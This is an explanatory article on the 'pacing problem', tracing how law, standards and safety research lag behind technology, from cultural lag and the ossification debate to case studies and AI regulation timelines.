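# The pacing problem: when technology outruns regulation and safety research, and whether the gap is a coordination failure

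## What is the pacing problem, and where did the idea come from?

The pacing problem is the growing gap between the speed of technological change and the speed at which laws, standards and safety knowledge adapt to it. Legal scholars in the United States named it in the late 2000s, with nanotechnology, genetic testing and the internet in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied the name to both the gap between AI systems and the rules governments make for them and the gap between what AI systems can do and what researchers know about making them safe. Some of these writers attribute the problem to a coordination failure, in which competing companies and states won't slow down alone even if all of them would be better off slowing down together.

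Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who helped bring the term "pacing problem" into use, summarized it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*: "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation." His summary is easier to agree with than to interpret, because it can express two claims that need different evidence.

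### Two claims under one name

The lag claim about the pacing problem is that law is behind technology, so the rules in force at a given moment do not fit the machines, drugs or software that people are using. The widening claim adds that this misfit is worse than it was a generation ago and will be worse again in ten years. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach made the lag claim when he remarked that there has always been a pacing problem. Adam Thierer, who quoted him in an essay for The Bridge (2018), added that Wallach and many other scholars now worry about the quickening pace of change, which leads them to the widening claim. The policy analyst David Rejeski (2011) wrote that the problem's seriousness depends on whether one believes that the gap is expanding.

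A statute that everyone agrees is obsolete proves the lag claim for that statute, but it doesn't support the widening claim, which requires comparing lags over time. Yet Marchant's one-liner implies the widening claim because it compares two speeds, and if technology moves faster than the law, the gap between them has to grow.

Suppose that a quantity lawmakers care about, such as the amount of computing that a thousand dollars buys, doubles every six months. If a law takes three years to draft and bring into force, the quantity doubles six times in the meantime and ends up 64 times as large. Unless the drafters anticipated that growth, their law fits the conditions that existed when they started.

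That lag is dramatic, but it is not yet widening. If the legislature starts again at once and takes another three years, the quantity grows 64-fold again. Both times, the law is three years out of date and off by a factor of 64. Only the absolute difference grows, from 63 units (64 minus 1) to 4,032 (4,096 minus 64). Steady exponential growth and steady lawmaking therefore produce a gap that widens only in absolute terms, and a writer who wants to alarm people can choose that measure.

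The gap widens on the other measures only if one of the speeds changes. If lawmakers take time *T* and the quantity has a doubling time *d*, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) while they work. The lag in years grows only if lawmakers get slower. The ratio grows if they get slower or if the doubling time gets shorter, and because both times are in the exponent, small changes in either have a large effect on it.

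| The quantity doubles every | Growth during a three-year law | Growth during a four-year law |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 256-fold |
| 4 months | 512-fold | 4,096-fold |

Most laws don't go out of date as the numbers rise, though the calculation assumes they do. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses complained that people who say the law cannot "keep up" rarely define what keeping up would mean. She pointed out that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and that the latest Holden car is subject to the ordinary rules. In her view, most technological developments don't require the law to change. A rule that applies above some fixed amount of computing power, unlike the law of murder, becomes more outdated with every doubling.

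A prompt rule can also be a bad one, and no measure of speed will show this. Jennifer Kuzma (2015), a policy scholar at the University of Minnesota, traced US oversight of genetically modified organisms through four phases in *Properly Paced* and concluded that government decisions, especially on crops, had mostly kept pace with the technology. But people continued to contest those decisions, and Kuzma doubted that the decisions were right in the longer term for safety, transparency or public confidence.

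### From cultural lag to the race metaphor

The complaint behind the pacing problem is much older than the term. The American sociologist William F. Ogburn introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922), according to *Sociology and Scientism*. Ogburn divided culture into a material part (tools, machines, buildings) and a non-material part that includes customs, beliefs, laws and institutions. Some of the non-material part exists to fit people's conduct to their material circumstances, and he called this the "adaptive culture". He thought that in modern times the material part usually changes first, causing a period of "maladjustment" until the adaptive culture catches up. His classic example, which the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* describes, is the time road builders took to adapt to the speed of cars.

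Ogburn's reasons for the lag are still convincing. Most American state legislatures met only every two years, often briefly, and there was a shortage of new ideas about how to govern. He also saw that the people who need a reform are often not the people who have to agree to it. Workers injured by factory machines needed compensation laws, but passing them required the agreement of a whole society, including the classes that would bear the cost. Germany had such a scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the idea cannot explain why Americans took so much longer. This cause of lag has little to do with speed, since even a quick legislature can fail to act when it is divided.

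He also acknowledged that lags are hard to measure because many changes are gradual. He could not say in which year the United States became an industrial nation, so he could not say exactly when its accident law began to lag. He warned, too, that a missing reform does not prove a lag, because some proposed reforms are bad. Both warnings apply to nearly everything later authors wrote about the pacing problem.

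David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a difficulty that would remain even if legislatures acted immediately. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see those effects, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for comparing AI policies, treats this Collingridge dilemma as one challenge and the pacing problem as another that compounds it. A lawmaker who acts early enough to avoid the pacing problem still faces the dilemma, because nobody yet knows enough to write a sensible rule. Faster technological change worsens the dilemma by shortening the period when people know enough to act and change is still affordable.

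Six years after Collingridge, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, said something close to the widening claim. Its *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986) examined how recorders, computer programs and electronic databases were affecting copyright. In the foreword, the office's director predicted that new information technologies would make many of the policy mechanisms then in force obsolete, and that even if Congress acted at once, it would need to be ready to act again within a decade. Later writers kept repeating the study's statement that technological change, once slow and ponderous, was "now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system." They tend to apply the line to law in general, although the study was about copyright.

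*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) gives the most careful account of what goes wrong. It sorts the problems that railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers, genetic testing and the internet caused for lawyers into four types.

- New conduct may call for a law of its own, whether to ban it, restrict it or encourage it. Nineteenth-century railways endangered their workers and the towns they ran through. Governments also subsidised their construction.
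- Nobody may be sure how an existing rule applies. When businesses took up computers, lawyers asked whether stored data counted as "writing" and whether software was tangible property on which a state could levy sales tax.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little, because the people who wrote it did not have the new conduct in mind. After genetic testing arrived, several groups feared that privacy and anti-discrimination laws left people at risk of genetic disease exposed to employers and insurers.
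- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

Each of the four is a mismatch that can arise after a single invention, regardless of how fast technology changes. Her list therefore details the claim that law lags behind technology but doesn't support the claim that the gap is widening. She was also wary of the image in her own subtitle, "The Law's Race to Keep Up With Technological Change". She argued that picturing law and technology as competitors in a race treats both as being at some measurable stage of progress, and that nobody had explained why that was appropriate. She still thought the image held an insight, because new technology lets people do things they could not do before, and existing rules may not suit the new conduct. An invention that only makes an old task easier, as the electric can opener did, requires no legal response.

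Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott restated the list two years later in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* Their first item was the failure to impose appropriate restrictions and precautions, and it no longer mentioned laws that encourage a technology. This small change makes a neutral list closer to a case for more regulation.

Not everyone who sees the gap wants to close it. Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." He called this a simple but unavoidable principle of modern life, and on the whole he welcomed it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, is more firmly opposed to new legislation. It argues that technological breakthroughs provoke wonder, then fear, then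 legislation, and that the resulting rules protect established firms and suppress experiment. It holds that the common law, the body of principles that judges build up case by case, already provides the general tools needed. This disputes the claim that law lags behind technology, since a general rule against negligence or fraud needs no update when the product is new. The argument is more convincing for technologies whose harms a court can put right afterwards than for those whose harms nobody can undo.

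### Who coined the phrase?

The word "pace" was in use long before the label "pacing problem." In 1967, two years before he became Chief Justice of the United States, Warren Burger wrote that it was not the law's role to keep fully in pace with science. The use of "pacing" as a name for the general problem seems to come from Arizona State University.

The university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics paid for the first few years of what its staff called the "Pacing Project". Peter French, the centre's director, credited the idea to three colleagues: Marchant, the engineer and ethicist Braden Allenby, and Joseph Herkert, who taught ethics and technology. According to ASU News' *LST, Lincoln Center faculty receive federal grant*, the centre put in $80,000, and the National Science Foundation then awarded $266,296 to continue the work. Arizona State University's *Adapting Law to Rapid Technological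 Change* gives the grant's start date as 1 October 2009, so the project and its name are older than that. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott wrote of 'this "pacing" problem' in the winter 2009 issue of the *Journal of Law, Medicine & Ethics*, and their quotation marks suggest they did not expect readers to know the term. Carvão and colleagues cite Bennett Moses's 2007 article alongside the Arizona group's book for the phrase, but she used the metaphor of a race. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert probably coined the term between them shortly before 2009, though the words are ordinary enough that an earlier use may turn up.

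*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) established the name with its subtitle, "The Pacing Problem". Its chapters are by lawyers, ethicists and engineers, and the words "Growing Gap" commit Marchant and his colleagues to the claim that the gap is widening. Marchant had told ASU News, when the project received its federal grant, that technology was advancing ever faster while the legal system's ability to respond was slowing. In terms of the arithmetic above, he was saying that *d* is shrinking and *T* is growing. He also said that the project's purpose was "to demonstrate that there is a problem", so the team had its conclusion before it had its evidence. In his own chapter, Marchant argued from trends in science, from particular statutes and court cases, and from ossification, the slowing of rule-making by agencies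 as procedural and evidential demands on them accumulate.

French, in his foreword, extended the problem from law to ethics. He began with the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812 and said they opposed only "machinery hurtful to commonality". French thought the weavers had asked a fair question about who controls technology, though he did not want to stop it. He argued that moral theories from the eighteenth century cannot answer that question. To choose the greatest good for the greatest number, one has to know roughly how many people a technology will affect and how, and with emerging technologies one usually doesn't, as in Collingridge's early stage. French also warned that the lag would "grow exponentially" if people let it increase, but he offered no measurement to support this.

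Andrew Askland, a legal scholar at the same university, argued in the book's introduction that the gap matters even if courts and legislatures catch up in the end. He conceded that, apart from special concerns such as consent from human subjects, one could let research run and bring in the law only when a product is about to reach the public. But he gave two reasons for officials to get involved earlier. The first is that officials who follow a technology from the start learn it more easily, while those who learn it late delay its introduction. The second is lock-in. Once people have built businesses and further technologies on top of a design, they may be unable to change it, even if a better design was available at the start. The lock-in argument is the stronger of the two, because it means that waiting can remove the option of a better rule as well as allow some years of harm.

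### Slow the technology or speed up the law

Marchant thought people could close the gap either by slowing or stopping the progress of science or by improving the legal system's capacity to adapt. He spent one sentence on the first option, writing that history shows it is highly unlikely, especially for technologies with significant economic, psychological or military value. He devoted the rest of the chapter to law and ended with a list of remedies that includes sunset clauses and specialist courts.

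At a round table in Tempe, Arizona, which the New Haven Independent reported in *Pacing and Progress*, Marchant said that when technology moves faster than oversight, one thing people need to do is slow the technology down, but that this probably wouldn't happen. He accepted that slowing would help but doubted that people would do it.

Kuzma, who sat on the same panel, objected. She asked who was controlling the pace of innovation and deployment in the first place. She argued that slowing down to consider the consequences need not mean adopting the precautionary principle, the doctrine that authorities should act to protect people while the risks are still uncertain. It could simply be called deliberation. "I am often struck by how easily we all dismiss that," she said.

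Her question shows that Marchant's prediction holds only as long as rival firms and governments cannot or will not agree to slow down. Economic and military value gives the people in them a reason to press on while their rivals do, but it is not evidence that technology has a momentum of its own. Marchant did not examine whether these people could reach an agreement. His judgement nonetheless spread with the term. The American Academy of Actuaries, in a discussion of rule-making, sets out the same two options and calls slowing technology nearly impossible.

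Rejeski described a dilemma for governments, which can hurry and risk ill-considered policies or keep to their usual speed and become irrelevant. Wallach and Marchant, writing in the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IEEE*, were more pessimistic. They expected traditional methods to produce either no regulation or bad regulation, because rushed rules will be obsolete almost as soon as they become law. This is one reason Marchant and others turned to soft law, meaning standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but that no state can directly enforce. Soft law can move faster because companies can adopt a code without waiting for a parliament. Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012), in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, reviewed eleven such arrangements in the United States, in the European Union and across borders.

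### The name moves to AI

The term at first kept its old meaning in AI policy. Carvão and colleagues define it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. They add that, according to other scholars, companies rolled out generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) faster than governments could develop policy for it, and that many of the risks became apparent only once the systems were widely used.

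The larger change came when people applied the name to gaps that don't involve a legislature. In September 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, published *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, which draws on the ITU's AI for Good summit that year. The report distinguishes three pacing problems.

The pacing problem is most familiar in regulation. Lan Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the summit that technology moves much faster than governance, and that this was probably the greatest obstacle to effective governance.

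Safety research is a more recent addition to the pacing problem. In AI, capability research aims to make systems able to do more, while safety research aims to make them behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that capabilities were growing exponentially or faster, while progress in safety and control was "linear at best, if not constant." He called the science of alignment and control, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and how to keep them in check, "mostly nonexistent." He made these remarks at a conference and gave no units for either rate. Capability has benchmarks and trend lines, but there is no agreed unit of safety knowledge, so the contrast between exponential and linear growth is currently a strong impression rather than a finding.

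The gap between safety and capability research also has different causes from the legal one. In Ogburn's and Marchant's accounts, procedures slow down a legislature, an agency or a court. Safety researchers face no biennial sessions or judicial review, and many work for the companies that do the capability research, whose managers decide how much of each to fund. Procedural delay therefore cannot explain a shortfall in safety research. Either safety is the harder scientific problem, or the managers have reasons to favour capability, or both.

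The third item on ITU's list is standards. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. He said the international standard for managing AI risk took four to five years to develop, which he thought far too long. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 256-fold in four years and 1,024-fold in five. His complaint is a difficulty for the Arizona programme, which treated soft law, including standards, as the quick alternative to slow statutes. A committee of volunteers that needs consensus across dozens of countries can take longer than a parliament.

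The similar term "pacing" refers to a policy of deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work and oversight can catch up. It is one proposed response to the pacing problem, but people can believe in the problem without supporting the policy, or the reverse. Marchant believed in the problem but set pacing aside in a sentence as unrealistic. Someone else might think that lawmakers are coping well enough and still want AI companies to slow down because safety researchers need the time.

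## Does law really lag behind technology?

Marchant gave two reasons for expecting the law to fall behind. Legislators write many statutes as if conditions won't change, and the institutions that could correct those statutes are getting slower. Either problem would be tolerable alone, since frequent revision could keep rigid rules current and rules that adjusted themselves would need less revision. Most of Marchant's examples involve both problems.

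### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Legislators can deal with only a few issues in any session. Marchant argued that they choose by headlines and political urgency more than by importance, so an issue has to wait for a brief "window", which often opens only after a disaster. Once they have passed a law, they may not return to it for years or decades. Congress puts renewal dates in many statutes, but when Marchant wrote, every federal environmental statute was past its renewal date. Gridlock can also keep a statute in force after members agree that it is obsolete, because they cannot agree on a replacement.

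In the United States, Congress leaves much of the detail to agencies, which write rules with the force of law. Under the usual procedure, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to comment, and then publishes a final rule with an explanation. In the 1970s federal judges began to take a "hard look" at those explanations, and to send rules back if officials had ignored an alternative or had not justified a change of policy. Presidents demanded cost-benefit analyses and had White House staff review them, and Congress required further analysis. The lawyer Donald Elliott told a conference at Duke University in 1990 that these demands had "ossified" rule-making, as Yackee and Yackee (2012) recount in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity used the idea in an influential article two years later, and Marchant relied on it.

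Courts are slow partly on purpose. Common-law judges follow earlier decisions, some of them centuries old, so that people can predict how the law will apply to them. Marchant accepted that judges can depart from precedent when the facts change. But a case can take many years from the first filing to the last appeal, and by then the products it concerns may no longer be on the market.

Marchant said that legislatures, courts and agencies were all slowing, but precedent, long cases and crowded legislative calendars are old sources of delay, and he gave no figures to show that they were getting worse. The only new source he described was the growing number of procedural demands on agencies. His claim that the law is slowing therefore depends heavily on whether American rule-making has ossified.

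### Ozone, food additives and Microsoft

By 1990 Congress had tried and failed several times to make states meet the national limit for ozone, a component of smog. It responded by adding a table to the Clean Air Act that sorted polluted areas into five classes. A "marginal" area, with a reading between 0.121 and 0.138 parts per million, had three years from 15 November 1990 to comply. An "extreme" area, at 0.280 or above, had twenty years but faced much heavier obligations. These thresholds were based on the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The Act also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that limit every five years, and in 1997 the agency replaced it with a stricter one, 0.08 parts per million averaged over eight hours.

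The table did not fit the new limit. Hourly readings give only a rough estimate of an eight-hour average, and a town could breach the new limit with readings too low for even the marginal class. The deadlines for marginal and moderate areas had also passed, in 1993 and 1996, before the new limit existed. The EPA tried to avoid these problems by enforcing the new limit under the Act's general provisions, which cover every pollutant. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that parts of the ozone provisions might well be "ill fitted" to the new limit. It still held the EPA's approach unlawful, because Congress had clearly required the table to be used for ozone areas, and left the agency to find a reasonable way of combining the two sets of provisions.

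A month later, the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act* (2001) warned that this would be difficult and would almost certainly lead to more litigation. More litigation followed, including a suit by a California air-quality district, which LexPlug's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* summarizes. Congress could have avoided most of the trouble by defining the classes as percentages above whatever limit was in force (the marginal class ended about 15 percent above the old one) and counting the deadlines from the day an area entered its class. The table would then have carried over to the new limit.

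In 1958, Congress added the Delaney Clause to the federal food and drug law, banning any additive that tests had found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time, people thought carcinogens were rare and that manufacturers could keep them out of food altogether. Scientists soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals might cause some form of cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of potential carcinogens. Officials at the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration tried to exempt additives that posed only a trivial risk, but judges repeatedly refused to let them, ruling that only Congress could change the law. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after passing the clause, but exempted only pesticide residues.

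In both cases officials saw the mismatch years before Congress dealt with it, but judges stopped them from fixing it. The delay came from a rule about who may change a statute, so it would have occurred however fast the officials worked. The mismatches arose because scientists had learned more about what ozone does to lungs and what high doses of chemicals do to laboratory animals, not because of a new technology. Marchant treated science and technology together, so the cases fit his argument, but they are better evidence that statutes lag behind science than that they lag behind technology.

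In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, alleging that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, mainly by trying to displace the Netscape Navigator browser. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled on the case, *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, on 28 June 2001. The judges observed that just over six years had passed since the earliest conduct in dispute, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry." They wrote that an order to stop that conduct might achieve little, because innovation had already made much of it obsolete, and that an order to restructure the company would have to restore competition in a market that had changed and was still changing. They threw out the trial judge's order to split Microsoft in two, partly because he had held no hearing on the disputed facts about remedies.

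Marchant quoted the passage about six years as an example of legal lag, and it is one as far as remedies are concerned. But just before that passage, the D.C. Circuit judges had called the length of the litigation "hardly problematic". They thought three years from complaint to appeal was remarkably quick for so large a case, and cited earlier ones that had taken longer, including an antitrust suit that took over five years to reach a trial decision in 1953. Half of the six years had passed before the government filed its complaint. The judges had little trouble applying the Sherman Act, which dates from 1890, to operating systems, and they upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. Microsoft argued only for a different measure of monopoly power, which the judges rejected. It did not ask them to judge conduct differently in fast-changing markets.

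Settling the remedy took much longer than reaching the verdict. Massachusetts appealed over the remedy, and the same court did not decide *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004) until 30 June 2004, about nine years after the conduct began. A century-old statute was adequate to establish that Microsoft had broken the law, but the courts were too slow to do much about it.

### Has American rule-making ossified?

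By 2012 more than 350 law reviews and other legal publications had cited McGarity's article, but few scholars had checked its thesis against a large set of rules. Yackee and Yackee reasoned that if the new procedures had ossified rule-making, agencies would issue fewer rules, take longer over each one, abandon more of their proposals, and turn to informal guidance that is not subject to them.

To test the predictions, they searched the government's official journal for every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules. They chose the department because its main agencies had existed throughout the period and because its work ranges from endangered species to mining and Native American affairs. They then compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, since the literature dates ossification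 to the mid-1970s.

The department issued more than 50 percent more rules per year, on average, in the later period. The share of proposals it abandoned hardly changed, but proposals took much longer to become final rules.

| Interior Department proposals | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Became final rules in the end | 89% | 88% |
| Of those, final within about 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
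| Of those, final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was mixed and on the whole weak. They pointed out that agencies still finished most rules within a year and the great majority within two, and asked by what standard this was too long. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the system has broken down, but a weaker one to Marchant, who needed only to show that it had slowed. The Interior Department, for example, once finished 90 percent of its successful proposals within one year but later needed two.

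The rise in output is also weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it came from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to decide which species to protect after Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. Demand for rules had risen, so the count does not show how many rules the department would have issued under lighter procedures.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the test had sampled mostly routine rules and so could show little about the rules that have ossified. He argued that agencies still make thousands of routine rules quickly, and that only high-stakes rules have ossified, roughly the hundred a year that the White House classes as economically significant. He conceded that believers in ossification, himself included, had often described it too broadly.

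Pierce also thought that the measurements started too late in the rulemaking process. Officials work for years on a proposal before they publish it, because judges will strike down a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. He cited a study of ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution, in which Wendy Wagner and two colleagues found that the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterward. He inferred that most of the Interior rules had taken six to eight years from start to finish. This inference is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because it applies a ratio from contested pollution rules to a department whose routine rules, by his own account, nobody should expect to be ossified.

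Pierce also objected to the dividing line. He argued that judges had begun to obstruct rule-making in the 1960s, and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 removed some of the worst obstacles, such as compulsory oral hearings. If he is right, the comparison does not separate the years before judicial obstruction from the years after it began. But then it is odd that Interior's rules became slower after 1975, when the Supreme Court was making the process easier. Hard-look review, which survived those decisions, may explain this, although the Interior figures don't isolate its effect.

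For a better comparison, Pierce used steamboats. In 1852 Congress set up a board to make safety rules for boilers. It required the board to give reasons but imposed no other procedure, and it gave the courts no power to review the board's work. Within five years the board had taken the steps needed to cut explosions by 80 percent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a modern agency with a similar mission, took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. The contrast is striking, but Pierce picked both cases for their outcomes. He also looked at statutory deadlines. A 1985 study found that the EPA had met only 17 percent of the 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. This proves that the agency was slower than Congress wanted, but not that it was slower than before, and legislators lose little by setting deadlines that no agency could meet.

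Other researchers have mostly failed to find ossification where the thesis predicts it.

- Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong analysed 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012).
- William Jordan followed 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the appeal court in Washington had sent a rule back. In all but five, the agency recovered at least part of what it had wanted, often just by explaining itself better.
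- Connor Raso counted the significant guidance documents of five federal agencies from 1996 to 2006. He found an average of only eight for every hundred formal rules, so agencies were not using guidance to avoid the procedures on any large scale.
- The Yackees covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, an article of 2010. Their results largely disconfirmed the thesis, and even suggested that procedural constraints may speed rules up, at least until a proposal has been pending for a long time.

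Studies of state agencies had similar results, with one exception. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders in all fifty states and reported that state agencies issue many rules and seem to do so quickly. *State Regulatory Review*, which also compared all fifty states, found that several procedural safeguards do reduce the amount of regulation that states create and enforce. Both results can be true, because an agency can issue some rules quickly while its procedures deter it from attempting others. The Interior study could not test for this deterrence, because an official who expects a ten-year fight may never publish a proposal, and counts of delays leave out rules that were never proposed.

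The dispute therefore leaves a gap in the evidence on the rules that matter most for new technology, which tend to be contested, technical and expensive. Pierce admitted that existing studies of economically significant rules cover only one or a few rules each, and called this "a major gap in our knowledge." The Interior figures suggest that such rules may take longer. Even after 1975, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60 percent of its endangered-species rules, which can be politically charged and depend on complex scientific evidence.

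### Objections to the idea of a lag

Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, argued in 1996 that cyberspace needed its own law no more than horses did, because general rules on sales, injuries and property already covered it. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, treat his "Law of the Horse" as the classic case against special statutes. European legislators pursue a related ideal, technology neutrality. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, explain that a neutral law regulates the uses and effects of technologies in broad terms, without singling out particular technologies, so that it can outlast them. The Microsoft verdict supports this approach.

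Currie and colleagues answer that AI is different, because its workings are opaque, it can change after release, and its risks depend on how people use it. A customer-service chatbot may be harmless until someone repurposes it to give mental-health advice. Their main example of the pacing problem is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022 and Italy temporarily banned over privacy concerns. But the Italian regulator acted quickly under general data-protection law that was already in force, so the example supports Easterbrook at least as much as it supports his critics.

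The Delaney Clause is a more serious difficulty for him. It was neutral by the usual definition, since it named no chemical or particular test and applied to additives that nobody had yet invented. It still went out of date because it was based on the assumption that carcinogens were rare. Neutral wording helps a law cover new products but doesn't protect the law when a factual assumption behind it turns out to be false.

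Someone also has to decide what general wording means for each new product, and that person can be slow too. Ojanen and colleagues asked 29 experts about European AI policy over two rounds in 2024. The panel largely agreed that a law's staying power would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The 29 were a small share of the 203 people invited, only two first-round respondents came from industry, and their answers were opinions about the future. Their view does fit the Microsoft case, where enforcement caused far more problems than the wording of the statute.

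Other critics accept that law is slow but doubt that this is always a fault. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, calls part of the lag planned. Regulators wait because an early rule could stifle a technology or waste effort on one that soon fails. A statute written for a new technology can also leave gaps by taking some activities out of the general law, and it may date quickly. Marchant conceded much of this. In 2011, when people could not agree on what "nanotechnology" covered, he thought it would probably be premature to regulate it, and he accepted that early rules can lock in an inferior design. He also gave an example of law running ahead of science, the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, in which judges and juries had to rule on safety before adequate data existed.

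The Delaney Clause supports these concessions better than it supports Marchant's thesis. Congress acted early and firmly on a belief that researchers soon overturned, and waiting a few years might have produced a better clause. The greater harm came from the decades afterwards in which nobody could amend it. How easily a rule about a young technology can be changed may matter more than when it is adopted. Karanai Margan writes, however, that rule-makers have traditionally aimed to publish rules that will never need to change. He also doubts that waiting is safe with AI, which keeps changing while regulators study it. Regulators who wait until the effects are clear will face the other half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by then the technology is hard to change.

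Marchant made another concession by citing Warren Burger's remark that the law need not keep fully in pace with science. One function of the law is to provide stability, so that people can sign contracts and build factories without fearing that the rules will change. In the Microsoft case, the D.C. Circuit judges similarly wrote that even when a court order comes too late to restore competition, law-abiding firms can learn from the ruling what they may and may not do.

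Besides protecting predictability, the ozone and Delaney rulings kept the choice with elected legislators by refusing to let agencies rewrite a statute. If agencies could repair outdated statutes by themselves, unelected officials would sometimes overrule Congress because they believed the science had moved on. Withholding that power causes some of the lag. This is a serious drawback when scientists have regarded a statute as obsolete for decades, and stability is a poor defence of legislators who never address a problem.

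A deeper objection is that the idea of law lagging behind assumes technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Law strongly influences which technologies appear. In 1990 California required carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles in model year 1998. The rule came before the cars, and regulators had to postpone and revise it repeatedly while engineers caught up. Patent law also affects which inventions are worth making, and Marchant himself reported complaints that outdated patent rules were holding back innovation.

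Companies also study the law before they decide what to build. Karanai Margan describes "regulatory entrepreneurs", firms that deliberately enter a business where the law is unclear or hostile and try to become too popular to ban. His example is the taxi company Uber under its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Such a firm includes the gap between law and technology in its business plan, and would have planned differently if the legislature had been quicker. This undermines the idea that law and technology move at independent speeds, since lawmakers and companies react to each other.

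Marchant's claim of a lag can still be true despite this objection. The ozone table stopped fitting the ozone limit whatever caused the change, and a mismatch that a company created on purpose still leaves its customers without protection. The objection is a stronger challenge to his conclusion that people must speed up the law because they cannot realistically slow the technology. If the law already affects which technologies companies develop, and when, then it can also affect how fast they develop them.

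### The version that survives

Marchant argued that the general problem remained despite his counterexamples, especially for foundational technologies such as biotechnology and computing. As evidence, he quoted more than a dozen statements from specialists who thought the rules in their fields had fallen behind. The quotations show that the belief was common, but they are poor evidence of a widening gap, because none of the specialists compared the lag in their own day with an earlier one. Some complained that no rule existed at all, but a legislature may choose to leave a field unregulated.

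The gap could also widen because technology is speeding up, but the figures Marchant gave for this are mixed. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years for 250 years, which is steady growth. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, then lengthened this to 18 to 24 months in the 1970s. By contrast, the computing power that $1,000 buys went from doubling every two years to doubling every year, and the cost of reading DNA fell 100,000-fold in a decade, halving about every seven months. Marchant also compared patent growth of 7 percent in 2004–2005 with 1.99 percent a year for 1883–1959, but this sets a single year against the average of a long period. Some fields have clearly accelerated, but it is harder to defend a single rate for technology as a whole.

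The evidence supports a narrower claim than Marchant's one-line summary of the problem. A law is likely to fall behind when it contains a fixed number, method of measurement or factual assumption that only a slow body can amend, as the ozone table and the Delaney Clause did. General rules about conduct, such as the ban on monopolization, last much better, although courts may apply them too late to repair the harm. The claim that the institutions themselves are slowing is well supported for one department's rules after 1975, plausible but unmeasured for the most contested federal rules, and undemonstrated for legislatures and courts.

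## How far behind AI is AI regulation?

The lag between AI and the law is easier to date than the lags Ogburn studied. Companies announce their models on known dates, and governments record when they propose, adopt and apply a rule, so the lag can be measured partly by subtracting one date from another.

The size of the gap doesn't show what kind it is. A government may have no rule for a new AI system, a rule that doesn't fit it, or a fitting rule that officials don't yet enforce. Slow procedure can cause any of these gaps, and so can people who have the authority to act but choose not to.

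| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Applies from | Proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU AI Act, first eight bans | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
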